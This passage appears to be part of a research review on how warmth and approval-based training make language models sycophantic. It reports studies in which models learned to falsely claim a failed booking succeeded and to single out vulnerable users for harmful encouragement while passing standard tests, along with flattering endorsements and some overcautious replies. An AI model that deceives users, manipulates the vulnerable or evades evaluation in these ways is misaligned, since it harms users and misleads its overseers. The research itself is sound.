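Adding more recordings doesn't guarantee much improvement. *Distilled HuBERT for Mobile Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports that doubling the training data with a second acted collection raised accuracy by only 1.2 per cent. The system also became worse at detecting sadness, apparently because the new actors expressed it more theatrically. MSP-Podcast, with over 3,700 speakers, is by far the largest of the four datasets in Zhang and colleagues' table. But fine-tuning Qwen2-Audio on it helped the model less on other datasets than fine-tuning on MELD did.

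More varied faces won't correct biased labels either. If annotators tend to see anger in neutral Black faces, adding more Black faces labelled by the same annotators will teach the system that mistake more thoroughly. Developers would need to change who does the labelling, or ask the people in the recordings what they felt.

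## What goes wrong when a model is trained to comfort or please?

Training a model to sound kind or to earn users' approval can make it agree more often with people who are mistaken. OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT for this reason in April 2025. Experiments have since found that flattering advice makes people more certain that they are right and less willing to apologise. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from warmth itself.

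### Why softening comes with sensitivity

When a friend fails an audition and asks whether the judges were unfair, many people say yes whether or not they believe it. The friend feels better and likes them for it. Human writing contains many exchanges like this, in which people offer sympathy and soften the facts together. A model trained on this writing can learn to do both, because the text doesn't show that the sympathy would have been just as kind without the falsehood.

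Training on approval adds to the problem when people prefer replies that agree with them. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes work by Sharma and colleagues in which replies that matched a user's stated view often earned higher ratings, and training for those ratings could make a model less truthful. Training with simulated users can have the same effect, since some of those in RLVER play people who want to hear that they did nothing wrong.

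Suppose a man writes that he has felt low since his father's heart attack, and that it comforts him to know that coughing hard can stop one. A model could sympathise and agree that this is useful to know. Or it could sympathise, say that it makes sense to want to be prepared, and explain that coughing doesn't stop a heart attack, so he should call an ambulance at once if someone has one. Both replies are warm, but the first is sycophantic and could lead to a death. It may also get the better rating, because it tells him what he hoped to hear and he doesn't know that it is false.

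### Warmer answers, more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a change of tone alone could produce such errors. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 chatbot replies in 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. The rewrites used more empathy, informal language and validation, but were supposed to keep the same meaning and facts. The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites: GPT-4o, Llama-70b, Llama-8b, Qwen-32b and Mistral-Small, all since superseded.

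The original and warm versions of each model answered the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and disinformation. In some versions of a question, the user also expressed a feeling, such as sadness, or said they believed a wrong answer.

| Questions | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 4.9 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
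| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| All four, adjusted for model and task | 7.4 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User expresses admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| User states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| User states a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These increases are large relative to the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4 to 35 per cent depending on the task. On average, the error rate for a task rose by about 60 per cent of its original value. The range of 10 to 30 percentage points given in the paper's abstract must describe particular models and conditions, because most of the average increases are lower.

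Sadness significantly widened the gap between the warm and original models, but anger and happiness did not. This fits the idea that the models had learned a human habit, since people are especially reluctant to contradict someone who is hurting.

In one example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, an original model was asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and answered that he killed himself in Berlin in 1945. The warm version called the question intriguing, said that many people believe he escaped, and cited declassified American documents in support. The Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study (2026) quotes a warm model as saying of coughing during a heart attack, "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

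The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, so they may have missed cases where GPT-4o softened a correction while making it friendlier. If so, the models would have learned that softening directly from their training examples, and more careful rewriting might prevent some of the harm.

#### What the controls rule out

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A general loss of ability from fine-tuning therefore can't explain the errors in the larger models. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so weakened safeguards are an unlikely cause.

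Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters rather than 877, and shorter replies tended to contain more errors. But adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The team also fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They were consistently lower than the warm models', and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of conditions. This is good evidence that neither the conversations nor the training procedure caused the warm models' higher error rates. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, put the share at around 90 per cent for Qwen-32b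 and Llama-70b alone, so the contrast may be weaker in GPT-4o.

The researchers also tested the three models without fine-tuning, instructing them to be warm. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after fine-tuning. But when the user stated a wrong belief, performance still dropped by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 in Llama-70b, so the trade-off between warmth and accuracy is not limited to fine-tuning.

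### Would any fine-tuning do the same damage?

The cold replies differed from the warm ones in more than warmth, and being direct may itself help accuracy. A stricter control would train a model on the same conversations without changing their tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using 15,870 conversations from the same source. They trained three small models on the original replies, on warm rewrites, and on rewrites in a tone suited to each topic.

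The table shows how accuracy changed, averaged over the three tests most like Ibrahim and colleagues' (general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine). The paper does not report these averages, but they can be calculated from its scores.

| Change in accuracy (points) | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone suited to the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4 | −6 | −4 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6 | −6 | −6 |
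| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −9 | −5 | −8 |

Training on the untouched replies did about as much harm as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the training conversations, which are long and varied, and the tests, which are mostly single factual questions.

That is convincing for these models, but it doesn't overturn the earlier study. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations and only small models, which may be easier to damage. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, only the smallest model, Llama-8b, lost general knowledge, and they ran the cold control only on larger models, which mostly kept their accuracy.

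The new study also provides little evidence on whether warmth increases sycophancy. Before any training, its three models chose the answer the user favoured more than 93 per cent of the time, so their sycophancy had little room to increase.

Another of Shi and colleagues' experiments suggests that warmth does do harm. They had GPT-4o write two sets of replies to the same 4,803 prompts, which resembled the tasks in the tests. One set was warm throughout. The other was direct for mathematics, firm with users who were wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. A test of honesty then checked whether the models trained on these replies contradicted, under pressure, the answers they gave otherwise. Models trained on the warm set scored 27, 22 and 55 per cent, and those trained on the varied set scored 42, 51 and 62. Since the prompts were identical, the difference must come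 from how GPT-4o wrote the replies, apart from any effect of chance.

Together, the two studies suggest that careless fine-tuning causes some of the damage blamed on warmth, and that using a warm tone for everything does further harm.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, as well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

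The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

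This is the company's own early assessment, and it can't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. But it fits what Meta's researchers found when they trained a chatbot on users' heart reactions. Giving approval a small weight did little harm, while a larger weight distorted the model's behaviour.

The update passed its checks because they also depended on approval. It did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it first liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the model anyway. The company has since said that problems with a model's personality can block a launch, even when users rate the model well.

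### Learning whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed a more extreme version of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking system failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the model badly for admitting it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

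In another setting, the model played a therapist to users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Most of them rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to give in. If two out of 100 such users want encouragement, a model that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98 of them. A model that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100, so training strengthens its use of any cue that helps it distinguish them.

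Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model learned to identify them accurately and encouraged their harmful habits, while behaving properly with everyone else. It identified them from descriptions implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

Such a model is hard to detect. The 2 per cent version scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and instead began to question whether the user really wanted to travel.

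The researchers had instructed the vulnerable users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would do so. The models were also small by today's standards, although the team found similar problems in one with 27 billion parameters. But even a small share of vulnerable users can matter. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 2 per cent of that was 10 million people.

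### What flattering advice does to people

Most flattery is less dramatic, such as telling someone after a quarrel that they did nothing wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models for this, including GPT-4o and earlier versions of Claude and Gemini. Across questions that asked for advice or described harmful behaviour, the models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

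The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had ruled against the writer of every post. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

To measure the effects, the team ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat. The table shows how much people who received endorsing replies differed from the others on a seven-point scale.

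| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and said they were more likely to return to the same adviser. A company that trains on such ratings would therefore reinforce the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

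The reply's tone, whether warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, made no significant difference to people's judgements of the conflict. Labelling the reply as AI-written didn't protect them either. The harm came from the endorsement, so a colder tone would not help if the chatbot still took the user's side. Warmth is dangerous when it makes a model more likely to endorse things it shouldn't.

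None of the experiments included a neutral reply. When the researchers tried to write one, readers often took it as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from flattery making them less so. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have felt pressed to apologise for something that wasn't their doing. The researchers also measured people's intentions right after the conversation, but didn't follow up to see whether they made peace.

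These judgements also depend on American norms, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. In a family that expects a younger person to apologise first, whoever was at fault, both the right advice and how much reassurance is excessive could be different.

### Can a model be both kind and accurate?

A model can be kind without saying anything false, as the better reply to the man who believed in coughing shows. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They leave open whether either would work, and don't claim that every way of making a model warmer will reduce its accuracy.

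A simpler approach is to make the model warm only when the situation calls for it. Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, and its general knowledge score fell from 73 per cent to 62 per cent. When they told it to use warmth for emotional content and directness for facts, it scored higher than with any of their other instructions, but it was sometimes too reserved when people needed emotional support.

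Shi and colleagues' training with varied tones had a similar drawback. It raised the rate at which Llama resisted the user's opinion from 3.7 to 9.6 per cent, so the model still agreed about nine times in ten. Models trained to be warm throughout received the highest empathy scores in 17 of 18 comparisons. The researchers also assigned one tone to each source of training examples, although a single message often mixes a feeling with a factual question.

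Emotional messages can also reduce accuracy without any sycophancy. Adding expressions of sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to medical questions lowered the untrained Llama's accuracy from 43 to 29 per cent. It sometimes responded with crisis resources instead of an answer, much as other models overrated the danger in ambiguous suicide cases. Training on varied tones reduced the drop to 4 points, but so did training on uniformly warm replies to the same prompts. The choice of training tasks probably mattered more here than the tone.

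*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to separate warmth from compliance by training models with a persona that is less inclined to go along with people. The proposed explanation is that a model's activations may contain one direction for warmth and another for compliance with unsafe requests. If these directions partly overlap, training a model to be warmer also makes it more compliant. In all four models tested, the method improved safety and left replies warmer than before training, with a modest loss of general knowledge. The evidence for the explanation is weaker, since the two directions ended up further apart than after ordinary warmth training in only three of the four models.

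#### What developers report

The best evidence from a model in everyday use comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company searched a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model classified 9 per cent of these as containing sycophancy, including 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side.

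Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back (18 per cent) as when they didn't (9 per cent). A test that stops after one reply would miss that difference.

Anthropic then invented relationship conversations in which users pushed back in similar ways. The model being trained wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them by the company's written principles rather than by whether the user would like them. To test the result, the company had newer models pick up partway through real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects.

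This suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy without waiting for users to start rewarding criticism. But Opus 4.7 differed from its predecessor in many ways, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement. The company also wrote the principles, built the test and used its own model as the grader.

Training a model to be less sycophantic can also go too far. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A user who has a sound plan but feels fragile could be worse off with such a reply than with a little flattery, yet the change would look like an improvement on a test that measures only excessive agreement.
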